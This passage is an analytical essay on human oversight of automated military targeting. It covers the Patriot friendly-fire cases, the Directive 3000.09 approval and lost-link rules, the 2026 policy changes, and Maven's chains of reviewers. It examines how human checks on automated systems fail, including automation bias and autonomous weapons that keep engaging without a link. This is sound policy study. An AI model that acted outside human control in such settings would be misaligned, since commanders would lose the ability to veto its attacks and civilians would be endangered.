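- The batteries used the same kind of radar and the same classification software. Hawley notes that a series of operational tests had already shown the software to be prone to misclassifying targets, but the warning did not reach crews' training.
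- The second battery made its identification after the centre had already called the track a missile. The summary does not establish whether its crew knew this when they first classified the aircraft, but the later reports increased everyone's confidence.
- Soldiers at both levels had similar training and often little experience. Hawley found that the Army's assignment practices tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at batteries and battalion centres alike.

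*An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by the MIT professor Theodore Postol, describes how two similar radars in the same operating mode can create a false missile target when both track one aircraft. A radar works out an object's distance from the time its own signal takes to return. If it picks up an echo of a neighbour's signal, it can place an object where none exists, and the system may then attach this "ghost" to a real aircraft nearby. Postol had earlier exposed the Patriot's poor record in the 1991 Gulf War, but his explanation came from outside the inquiry. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. If Postol is right, a second battery nearby could help cause a false alarm and then appear to confirm it.

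American radar aircraft were tracking friendly flights, and their crews could in theory have told the batteries to hold fire. But the Defense Science Board found that the communication links and the means of matching tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its own battalion, so even the connected battery was mostly in touch with other Patriot crews.

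### Isolation, shared error and the findings

The official findings only partly support the conclusion that isolation removed a check in the first case and that a shared error caused a check to fail in the second.

The battery's isolation was one of eight factors in the loss of the Tornado, and it probably contributed to another, the missing Mode 1 codes. But the F/A-18 case gives good reason to doubt that a connection to the battalion would have saved the Tornado, because battalion staff might have accepted the battery's report, as the other centre did eleven days later. The board's finding depends on the battalion having better information about friendly aircraft than the battery had, and the Defense Science Board found that such information often failed to get through.

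Central Command's account of the F/A-18 case describes a shared error, in which people at all three places misread the same aircraft and reassured one another. Their agreement was weak evidence, as in the earlier calculation where something misled three approvers at once. But the soldiers also breached launch procedures. If the missing step would have brought in someone with different information, the failure came partly from bypassing the check and not only from the shared error.

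Nobody disagreed in either case, so neither shows how the Army would have settled a disagreement. The crew held authority in the first case, under the self-defence rule, and the battalion held it in the second. When the first battery could not consult its battalion, the default was to act. That default was defensible for a unit facing missiles, but the Army had also given it to crews whose airspace was full of friendly aircraft.

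### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

Hawley reports that US Patriot units fought eleven engagements in the main phase of the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so the friendly-fire share was 18%. With so few engagements, one fewer accident would have made it 10% and one more would have made it 25%. The share also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If the Patriots had faced 90 ballistic missiles and made the same two mistakes, it would have been about 2%. There was one friendly shootdown for about every 20,000 coalition flights.

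The Patriot's successes in 2003 are better established than those in 1991, when it brought down at most four of 47 Iraqi Scuds, as congressional investigators later concluded. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports nine intercepts in nine attempts. The Defense Science Board counts eight successes and one probable success, and reports that none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Slower approval to fire might have let some of them through.

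That benefit came entirely from defence against ballistic missiles. Since Hawley's eleven engagements include no real anti-radiation missile, the self-defence rule that permitted the shot at the Tornado led to the loss of a friendly aircraft and stopped no enemy weapon. The Army could not have known this beforehand, and a rule can be worth having even if the threat never comes. But the Army could have made the self-defence rule stricter without changing the rules for ballistic missiles.

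### Why crews believed the classification

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the shootdowns. He was worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team looked for the reasons such mistakes had become almost inevitable, rather than retracing the crews' actions step by step, which earlier inquiries had done.

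Part of the explanation was the Patriot's apparent success in 1991, which encouraged a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Training consisted largely of drills that crews could master without learning to judge an unusual situation. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Hawley warns against blaming the soldiers too much, as they did what they had been trained to do.

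Hawley found that the Army had assumed those soldiers could compensate for known problems with the software's classification but had never tested the assumption. Meanwhile, developers kept looking for technical fixes, including more use of artificial intelligence. A human approver who has learned to accept the computer's classification adds little protection, even though the weapon still formally has a human in the loop.

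The Defense Science Board similarly found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but not skies where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, told SpaceNews that the findings confirmed the system had performed as designed. The two views are compatible, because a system can work as designed and still be poorly suited to conditions its designers did not plan for.

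Analysts differed over how much delay more human control would cause. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, thought operators could take a larger part in the decision without much delay. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, hoped that changes to the Patriot would be enough and that the accidents would not lead the Pentagon to slow future operations. Coyle's view fits the British finding that a short wait would probably have changed the Tornado's classification, though operators have less time to wait when a ballistic missile is seconds from the edge of a battery's range.

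### Advice against batteries that fight alone

Within months of the shootdowns, the Army Center for Lessons Learned produced a briefing that recommended running the systems manually. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* also quotes this advice from the briefing: "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units."

The first recommendation fits the Tornado case much better than the F/A-18 case, in which the battery was already connected. The briefing also described electronic identification as unreliable and favoured procedural methods that would have covered both cases, such as areas that commanders set aside in advance for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board likewise proposed safe return corridors. A crew that knows where friendly aircraft will fly has evidence that does not depend on a transponder, the Patriot's software or a working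 radio. But planners must tell everyone about the corridors and keep them current, and the Tornado's planners had not even allowed for the batteries' locations.

Adding more electronic checks can make identification less reliable. According to the briefing, earlier exercises had shown that aircraft transponders could jam when too many systems challenged them at once. With dozens of Patriot batteries in one region, each extra challenge from the ground could make it harder for an aircraft to answer the others.

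### What changed afterwards

By December 2004 the Army was fitting battalion centres with satellite radios that connected them by voice and data to the higher headquarters with authority over identification and engagement. The radios let a battalion consult someone outside the Patriot units, which addressed the gap exposed by the F/A-18 case. New software was meant to identify and classify objects better and to improve how tracks were matched.

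A larger change would have moved the decision to fire out of the control van. In a 2006 test, the Army put a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post, modelled on the combat centres on Navy cruisers. Hawley saw this as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run engagements. It still had to be shown that the new centre could improve decisions and make them quickly enough. A crew that must wait for a distant centre also needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact, a problem faced by the battery that shot down the Tornado.

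In the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still far too frequent. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new software than the Army's standard provided. Hawley's team came under enormous pressure to support releasing the software on a promise of later fixes, though it also persuaded the Army's air-defence school to begin changing its training. The wider effort to connect the batteries continued for years. GAO's *Patriot Modernization* (2016) describes nearly $1.1 billion in spending on upgrades and a request for another $1.8 billion over five years for work that included connecting Patriot components to a central command network.

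### A cruiser that did not know its links had failed

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which it was protecting in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook them for cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. One missile destroyed an aircraft after its crew had ejected, and the other missed by one or two aircraft lengths. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the official causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning the crew did not challenge their captain firmly enough.

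The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had far better connections than the battery in Kuwait, but they kept failing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the 152-page investigation, reports that Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. People aboard the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch did not know their IFF system was not working. A rule for lost links can only help a crew that knows its links are down, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait at least knew that their communications equipment had not arrived.

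Other people in the strike group were in a position to intervene. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a veto that slow could have protected only other aircraft, including one the cruiser had also targeted but not fired on.

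Investigators blamed the captain most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their finding that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the crew. They also faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. This is harsher than the American verdict on the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had less information and less time. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 and has since spent more than $55 million correcting flaws in the cruiser's combat system, some of which other ships shared.

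Friendly fire has continued in the war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). The pilot survived. Central Command has not yet finished its full investigation or explained who approved the shot and what information they had.

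## The US rules for weapons that select targets and lose contact

In November 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, the Pentagon issued its first general policy on weapons that select their own targets. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, no other country had published a policy as detailed. The Pentagon replaced it on 25 January 2023 with the current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

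That version still appears to be in force in early December 2026, although its replacement is overdue. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version has become public. An unannounced change is possible, because the secretary must report any change within 30 days but only to the congressional defence committees (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

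The directive is department policy, not law, so the secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It governs two decisions. Senior officials decide whether the armed forces may develop and field a type of weapon, and a commander or operator then decides when and how to use it.

### Three signatures, twice

The directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs two approvals. Before formal development, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, which means making the weapon available for real operations, the same officials must approve it, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces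 the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Together, the reviews cover whether the design allows for human judgement, whether it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, how the weapon performed in realistic tests, and whether it is lawful.

All three officials must approve a weapon. Under this rule, a drone with five minutes to act would miss many good strikes, but the rule does much less harm here because no target can escape while the officials review test reports. If each official always answers and independently makes the wrong decision on 5% of both good and bad weapons, all three would approve about one in 8,000 bad weapons and 86% of good ones.

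They are unlikely to be independent, though, because they read the same test results. The job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is to challenge such results, but Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The waiver is a larger weakness. In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. An official whose colleagues refuse to sign can try to bypass them this way, since a waiver needs only two officials, one who asks and one who agrees, instead of the three who must otherwise sign. The Department of Defense's 2012 version did not let the deputy secretary waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews of the weapons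 they buy.

An approval covers a weapon with particular algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. The weapon needs a new review if a change in any of these takes it outside what the officials approved. These limits are tighter than the ones NATO governments set on categories of target in 1999, but both share a weakness, because someone has to judge whether a change is large enough to count. A working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. The directive sets no expiry date for approvals.

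Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review and go through ordinary procurement instead:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, provided that they have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and whose targets are objects and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that attack objects in defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
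- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably fall under the exemption for defending bases, so the three officials would not have to review the kind of weapon that shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18.

### What "appropriate" judgement means

Once a weapon is fielded, these officials have no part in individual strikes. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that describes it as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions within one weapon.

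Human judgement also need not mean that a human picks each target. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes a requirement that a person assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The directive thus requires several parties to approve a type of weapon but may leave approval of each attack to a single platform. A commander who wants someone to be able to veto attacks in real time has to choose a weapon that allows this and keep its link working.

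This order makes sense for weapons that must react within seconds, since three officials can spend months examining a type of weapon beforehand. But they can only judge how often it is likely to make mistakes, and cannot predict the circumstances of a particular use, such as a bus stopping next to the launcher.

### Two rules for a lost link

The 2012 version barred a semi-autonomous drone that lost communications from attacking targets not "previously selected by an authorized human operator". This rule did not cover autonomous weapons or weapons on crewed platforms.

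The 2023 directive omits that rule. The omission has a limited effect because a semi-autonomous weapon, by definition, engages only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not it has a link. A drone that began choosing its own targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode, so it would lose its exemption and need the three signatures. However, designers no longer have an explicit instruction to plan for jamming in this way.

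The other rule, which is still in force, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The 2012 version mentioned only time. Human Rights Watch, which dislikes much of the 2023 text, welcomed the added limit on area.

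An approved autonomous weapon that loses contact may keep attacking until it reaches its limits on time and area. It must then stop, because it cannot obtain operator input without a link. The directive sets no maximum for these limits, which could be ten minutes over one valley or several days over a stretch of sea.

The directive requires designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and it lists degraded communications, jamming and decoys among the causes. It adds that minimising them does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets", so the aim was clearly not for weapons to hold fire whenever the link fails.

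### One drone, three moments

Suppose a commander sends the drone from the opening example to spend 45 minutes searching 20 kilometres of road for mobile missile launchers. The drone could be a semi-autonomous model or an autonomous model that has passed both reviews. The table shows what the directive would allow if the link failed and stayed down. Rules of engagement could be stricter.

| When the link fails | Semi-autonomous model | Autonomous model |
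|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has selected a target | It can keep watching but cannot attack | It can find and attack launchers on that road until its time runs out |
| While the operator is considering a proposed target | It cannot attack, because a proposal is not a selection | It can select the launcher itself |
| After the operator has selected the launcher | It can finish that attack within its limits, but cannot start another | It can finish that attack and look for more launchers, within its limits |

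The middle row leaves a practical problem that the directive does not address. If the operator presses "approve" just as the link fails, the operator has selected a target but the drone may not have received the message. A cautious designer would let the drone act only on approvals it has received. But without an acknowledgement, the operator would not know whether the attack was going ahead, and might send a second drone to a target that the first was already attacking.

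In the last row, the danger is that circumstances change. If the launcher leaves the 20-kilometre stretch, both models must break off the attack. If it drives into a tunnel and an identical vehicle comes out, the semi-autonomous model may not attack the second vehicle, because selecting one launcher does not select every launcher of that type. If a bus pulls up beside the launcher, the operator would probably want to cancel the attack but can no longer do so. Whether the drone stops then depends on its design and the limits it was given. The senior reviewers must check that an autonomous design accounts for risks to non-targets, but they do not review purely semi-autonomous weapons.

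Suppose a third kind of drone, supervised and autonomous, is protecting a convoy of uncrewed trucks from attacking drones. It is exempt from senior review, and an operator must be able to step in and end its engagements, which is impossible when the link fails. The 2023 directive doesn't establish whether the drone must then stop, or whether it still counts as supervised. The same problem applies to base defence, because the 2023 version extended the exemption to networked weapons located away from the base they protect, and these weapons depend heavily on their links. Their time and area limits still apply, but a defensive weapon's limits may be generous because attacks could come at any time.

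### The changes of 2026

Several documents of 2026 press for faster use of autonomous weapons, but none of them has publicly changed who must approve one.

In January Hegseth issued a memo on making the Pentagon an "AI-first" fighting force. According to Arms Control Today, it requires suppliers to accept that the military may put their AI models to "any lawful use", and implies that the department will reassess its earlier restraints. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would not allow the Pentagon to use them for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defence but current AI was too unreliable to power them. Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court in March.

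In effect, Anthropic was asking to be an approver that would always refuse two kinds of use. The Pentagon's position was that the military should decide on lawful uses. The Pentagon has a good argument, since a supplier is not accountable for the conduct of a war, but the supplier may know the model's weaknesses better than the officials who approve its use. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

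The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor them. If the action is an attack by a weapon, the system is a supervised autonomous weapon, which the directive already allows. The directive does not apply to software that only recommends targets, because it covers only weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much more software under review.

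The June memorandum calls for a directive that keeps pace with AI while respecting "the chain of command and operational authorities", and for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A yearly review makes sense, since the 2012 version stayed in force for a decade. But weapons stay in use for longer than a year, and the memorandum's published order doesn't specify whether a weapon approved under one version of the directive would have to meet the next.

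The September memo on counter-drone equipment suggests how the Pentagon might speed up such approvals. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, officials who refuse a request must send their reasons in writing to a joint task force, and services may not repeat a safety review of the same equipment for the same use unless something important has changed. Reusing a good review saves time and has few drawbacks, but requiring written reasons only for refusals makes it more work to refuse a request than to approve one.

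### A new command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the forces' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command's approved mission as building and sustaining uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. The announced plans give it no role in approving strikes, and the approvers under the directive stay the same.

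The new command could still affect what those approvers see. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the office planning the command can already influence testing priorities. Hegseth also wants the command to have powers like those of an armed service. Under the directive, the services develop weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders use them as approved. Special Operations Command already does both, and the new command would too if it gained those powers. The headquarters that most wants to use a drone might then also supply the evidence for approving it.

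The plan is for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The president can create it without new legislation but must notify Congress, which would probably have to grant some of its budget and purchasing powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the command has weak prospects for support in this year's defence bill. The officials in charge have written that the secretary can delegate whatever authority is available without legislation.

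### The Senate's version

The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the directive's senior review into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. Under the bill, human judgement would require that people can supervise a weapon, intervene, end its attacks and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. It would also require weapons to record how they selected targets and to give their controllers enough data to monitor them.

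These requirements are clearer than "appropriate levels", but they fit a drone with a working link better than a jammed one. People can supervise the drone on the road for the first ten minutes, but it then loses contact for the other 35. If it is enough that people can intervene while the link works, the bill would change little for jammed weapons. If they must be able to intervene throughout an attack, the bill would rule out the autonomous model in the conditions it was built for. Arms Control Today's account of the text does not make clear which is required, and the fail-safe clause could support either reading. A smaller difficulty is that a drone that destroys itself in the attack also destroys any records it has not sent.

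The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a repository might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, whose training did not account for the known faults in their software.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the committees will have to start again, though they might well write something similar. Arms Control Today notes that the committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the committee.

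### Ten projects under review

The directive requires that AI in weapons be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and in October GAO published a review of how projects were following them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300 that the Pentagon is building with AI. The ten include weapons, as well as tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

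- Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their project in operations.
- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which date from a 2021 memo.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The sample is small and some projects are at an early stage, so four out of ten is weak evidence about the other 290 or more. An official who has found risks may also be doing a better job than one who has found none.

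The answers about monitoring are the most worrying for the approval system. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review is fielded, the three officials must verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in its surroundings, data or use. A project team that doesn't know whether there will be monitoring is not ready for that review. Some of the ten may never need the review, but a commander who relies on a targeting tool also needs to know if it becomes less accurate.

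The division that teaches Pentagon staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and GAO reports that the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the responsibilities of the body that oversees the policy and address the understaffing, and the Pentagon agreed. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

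### The Pentagon and its critics

The Pentagon's case rests largely on jamming. A former official whose office rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that the war in Ukraine has shown AI-enabled weapons to be both useful and necessary, because electronic warfare can cut off remotely piloted ones. Another article in the magazine adds that talk of humans "in the loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, which even many ordinary weapons lack. Nobody supervises a homing missile after launch, for example. On this view, what matters is the judgement a person makes before releasing the weapon.

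That argument holds for a homing missile, which flies for minutes towards something a person chose. It is weaker for a drone that searches a road for 45 minutes and attacks something nobody has seen. The longer and wider the search, the less the commander can judge at launch.

The Pentagon has also described its policy in a way that the directive does not support. In June an official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The phrase does not appear in the directive, which defines and permits weapons that need no further human input after activation. The Congressional Research Service likewise states that the requirement for human judgement is not a requirement for a human in the loop. The official may have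 meant that a person always decides to deploy the weapon, but a reader could easily take the statement as a promise that a person approves each attack.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warns of more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warns that an enemy might trick a hastily tested weapon into killing civilians or allied soldiers so that the host country closes its bases to US forces. He asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS interviewed him in mid-June. Michael Horowitz, who led the update of the directive under President Biden, is less worried. He expects the military to insist on weapons that work reliably, and thinks Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

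Horowitz's confidence about ordinary malfunctions is reasonable, because commanders do not want weapons that miss. It is less reassuring about Gallego's trick, because an enemy would design it to exploit whatever the tests did not cover.

Human Rights Watch focuses on gaps in the directive itself, including the waiver and the failure to define "appropriate" or name anyone to decide what it means. It also objects that the 2023 version changed a promise to "ensure" that weapons are robust into one to provide "sufficient confidence" that they are, and deleted several references to "control". A Pentagon official explained the deletions by saying the word had caused confusion about how control differs from judgement.

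Secrecy makes these objections hard to assess. In 2019 a spokesperson said that the Pentagon had not yet had to put any weapon through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon, asked about the new version, declined to discuss any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the three officials have ever refused one. Congress now gets more information than the public. It requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires notice of every waiver. The committees cannot veto a waiver, but they can question officials and restrict funds.

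More than 70 countries have called for a treaty that would go further than the directive. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want it to ban weapons that target people, as well as weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control". The United States has opposed a treaty and prefers voluntary commitments. "Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", so the two sides could still disagree over whether a commander who sets limits of 45 minutes and 20 kilometres has enough control over a jammed drone. But Human Rights Watch takes control to include the physical act as well as the judgement behind it. The autonomous model would probably stop meeting that standard as soon as it lost its link, while under the directive it could keep hunting launchers until its time limit.

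## Targets proposed by AI and approved by a chain of people

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the Pentagon's directive. Several people in turn examine each target it proposes, and a commander approves it, but the software prepares much of the material they review. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to prepare their first attacks in the 2026 war with Iran. One of those attacks killed more than 150 people at a school.

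The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main industry partner. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting system, which puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version.

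### From detection to attack

Suppose a satellite photographs the launcher from the opening example. In the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a targeting officer describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps would have handled such a picture in 2023. Image-recognition software marks the vehicle as a possible launcher and shows the mark to the whole staff at once. Analysts accept or reject it. Staff then check the target against three documents that the commander approved earlier: a list of the most valuable kinds of target, the standards for selecting one, and a matrix for deciding how to attack it. They use Target Workbench, a part of Maven, to send the target to an artillery unit's computers or an air operations centre.

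Nominating a target takes very little effort. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* describes a video in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer moves a detection into the targeting process with "left click, right click, left click". Maven then ranks the available weapons by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack and watch the result on the same screen.

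Planned strikes involve more people. The table combines the officer's account with official descriptions of US targeting. Some details may have changed since the last public edition of the doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

| Step | What Maven does | What people do | Consent or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks possible targets in images | Analysts accept or reject each mark | Neither formally, but a rejection usually ends the matter |
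| Nomination | Moves the mark into the targeting process | An operator selects it | A proposal |
| Vetting | Shows intelligence from many sources together | Intelligence agencies examine what the object is, where it is and what is near it, then vote | Advice |
| Validation | Passes the target's file to the next office | Staff and lawyers check it against the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's aims | Advice that the commander normally needs |
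| Collateral damage | Shows civilian populations on the map | Specialists check the no-strike list and estimate the harm | Advice, but a high estimate can send the decision to a more senior commander |
| Approval | Carries the request up the chain and proposes weapons | The commander, or a delegate, approves or refuses | Consent |
| Attack | Sends the order and shows the result | A crew launches the weapon | Carries out the order, but should cancel if the target proves not to be military |

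In briefing slides, the Joint Staff describes the agencies' vote as advice on each target. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's training guide, the commander's decision is a separate phase after target development and the analysis of weapons. So the commander is the only person in the chain who formally decides. But the analyst at the start has more power than the table suggests. Nobody later in the chain sees a target that the analyst has rejected, and a target that the analyst accepts goes forward with a human's approval attached.

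### Whether several reviewers make several checks

Maven's main attraction is that everyone sees the same picture at the same time. This stops two offices from working with different versions of the facts, but it also means one wrong record reaches everybody. The chain would be very safe if the reviewers all worked from separate evidence, since a wrong target would then have to get past every one of them.

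Suppose the database lists a school as a barracks, and reviewers can discover the error only by looking outside Maven, perhaps at a public map. If each of six reviewers independently has a 10% chance of catching it, all six will miss it 53% of the time. Adding a seventh reviewer lowers that only to 48%. One person assigned solely to check outside sources, who catches 80% of such errors, would lower it to 20% even without the other six.

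The no-strike list does not solve this problem. The Department of Defense's instruction on collateral damage includes procedures for nominating protected places and changing their status. A school that nobody has nominated gets no protection from the list, no matter how many people consult it.

Software can also give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven at its start, has said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On those rough figures, staff who no longer had to gather data could examine each target for about 33 times as long, or examine about 33 times as many targets for as long as before. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, which is plausible if commanders use the extra time to examine each target for longer.

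The Army's goals point towards the second. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time per decision for all the checks in the table.

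### How closely people check a machine's work

Critics of military AI often warn of *automation bias*, a tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, argues that this bias leaves operators vulnerable to bad recommendations but gives no measurements. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch measured the effect in a circuit-board experiment. People working alone found 84% of the five faults the robot missed, while people working after the robot found 66%.

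If three reviewers in a row each caught errors independently at the higher of those rates, 0.4% of errors would get past all three. At the lower rate, 3.9% would, almost ten times as many. A modest drop in each person's attention therefore multiplies missed errors by much more in a chain than with a single reviewer.

The comparison with targeting is loose because anyone who looked carefully could see the faults on the boards, while a wrong entry in a database may look exactly like a right one. Maven is closer to Cymek's other experiment, in which second inspectors searched for less time when they could see the first inspector's marks. A lawyer who receives a target from Maven similarly knows that an analyst has already accepted it.

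The Army could directly measure how well a chain of reviewers catches false targets. In June 2023, the 18th Airborne Corps held an exercise in which organisers gave analysts thousands of detections to strain them. The Army Research Laboratory and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency recorded the results to improve the models and plan imagery collection. If organisers of a similar exercise planted false targets with convincing files among the detections, they could count how many passed every reviewer and how many later reviewers caught after the first had missed them.

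### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. In Kosovo, NATO's target list had just passed 900 after 78 days.

That is at least one target every 86 seconds, but nobody had to approve them at that pace, because planners had chosen many of them beforehand. The time pressure came earlier. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, cites interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They said that President Trump's administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise targets. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven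 condensed much of that work into several minutes.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using AI to sift data. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that he said humans always make the final decision to attack.

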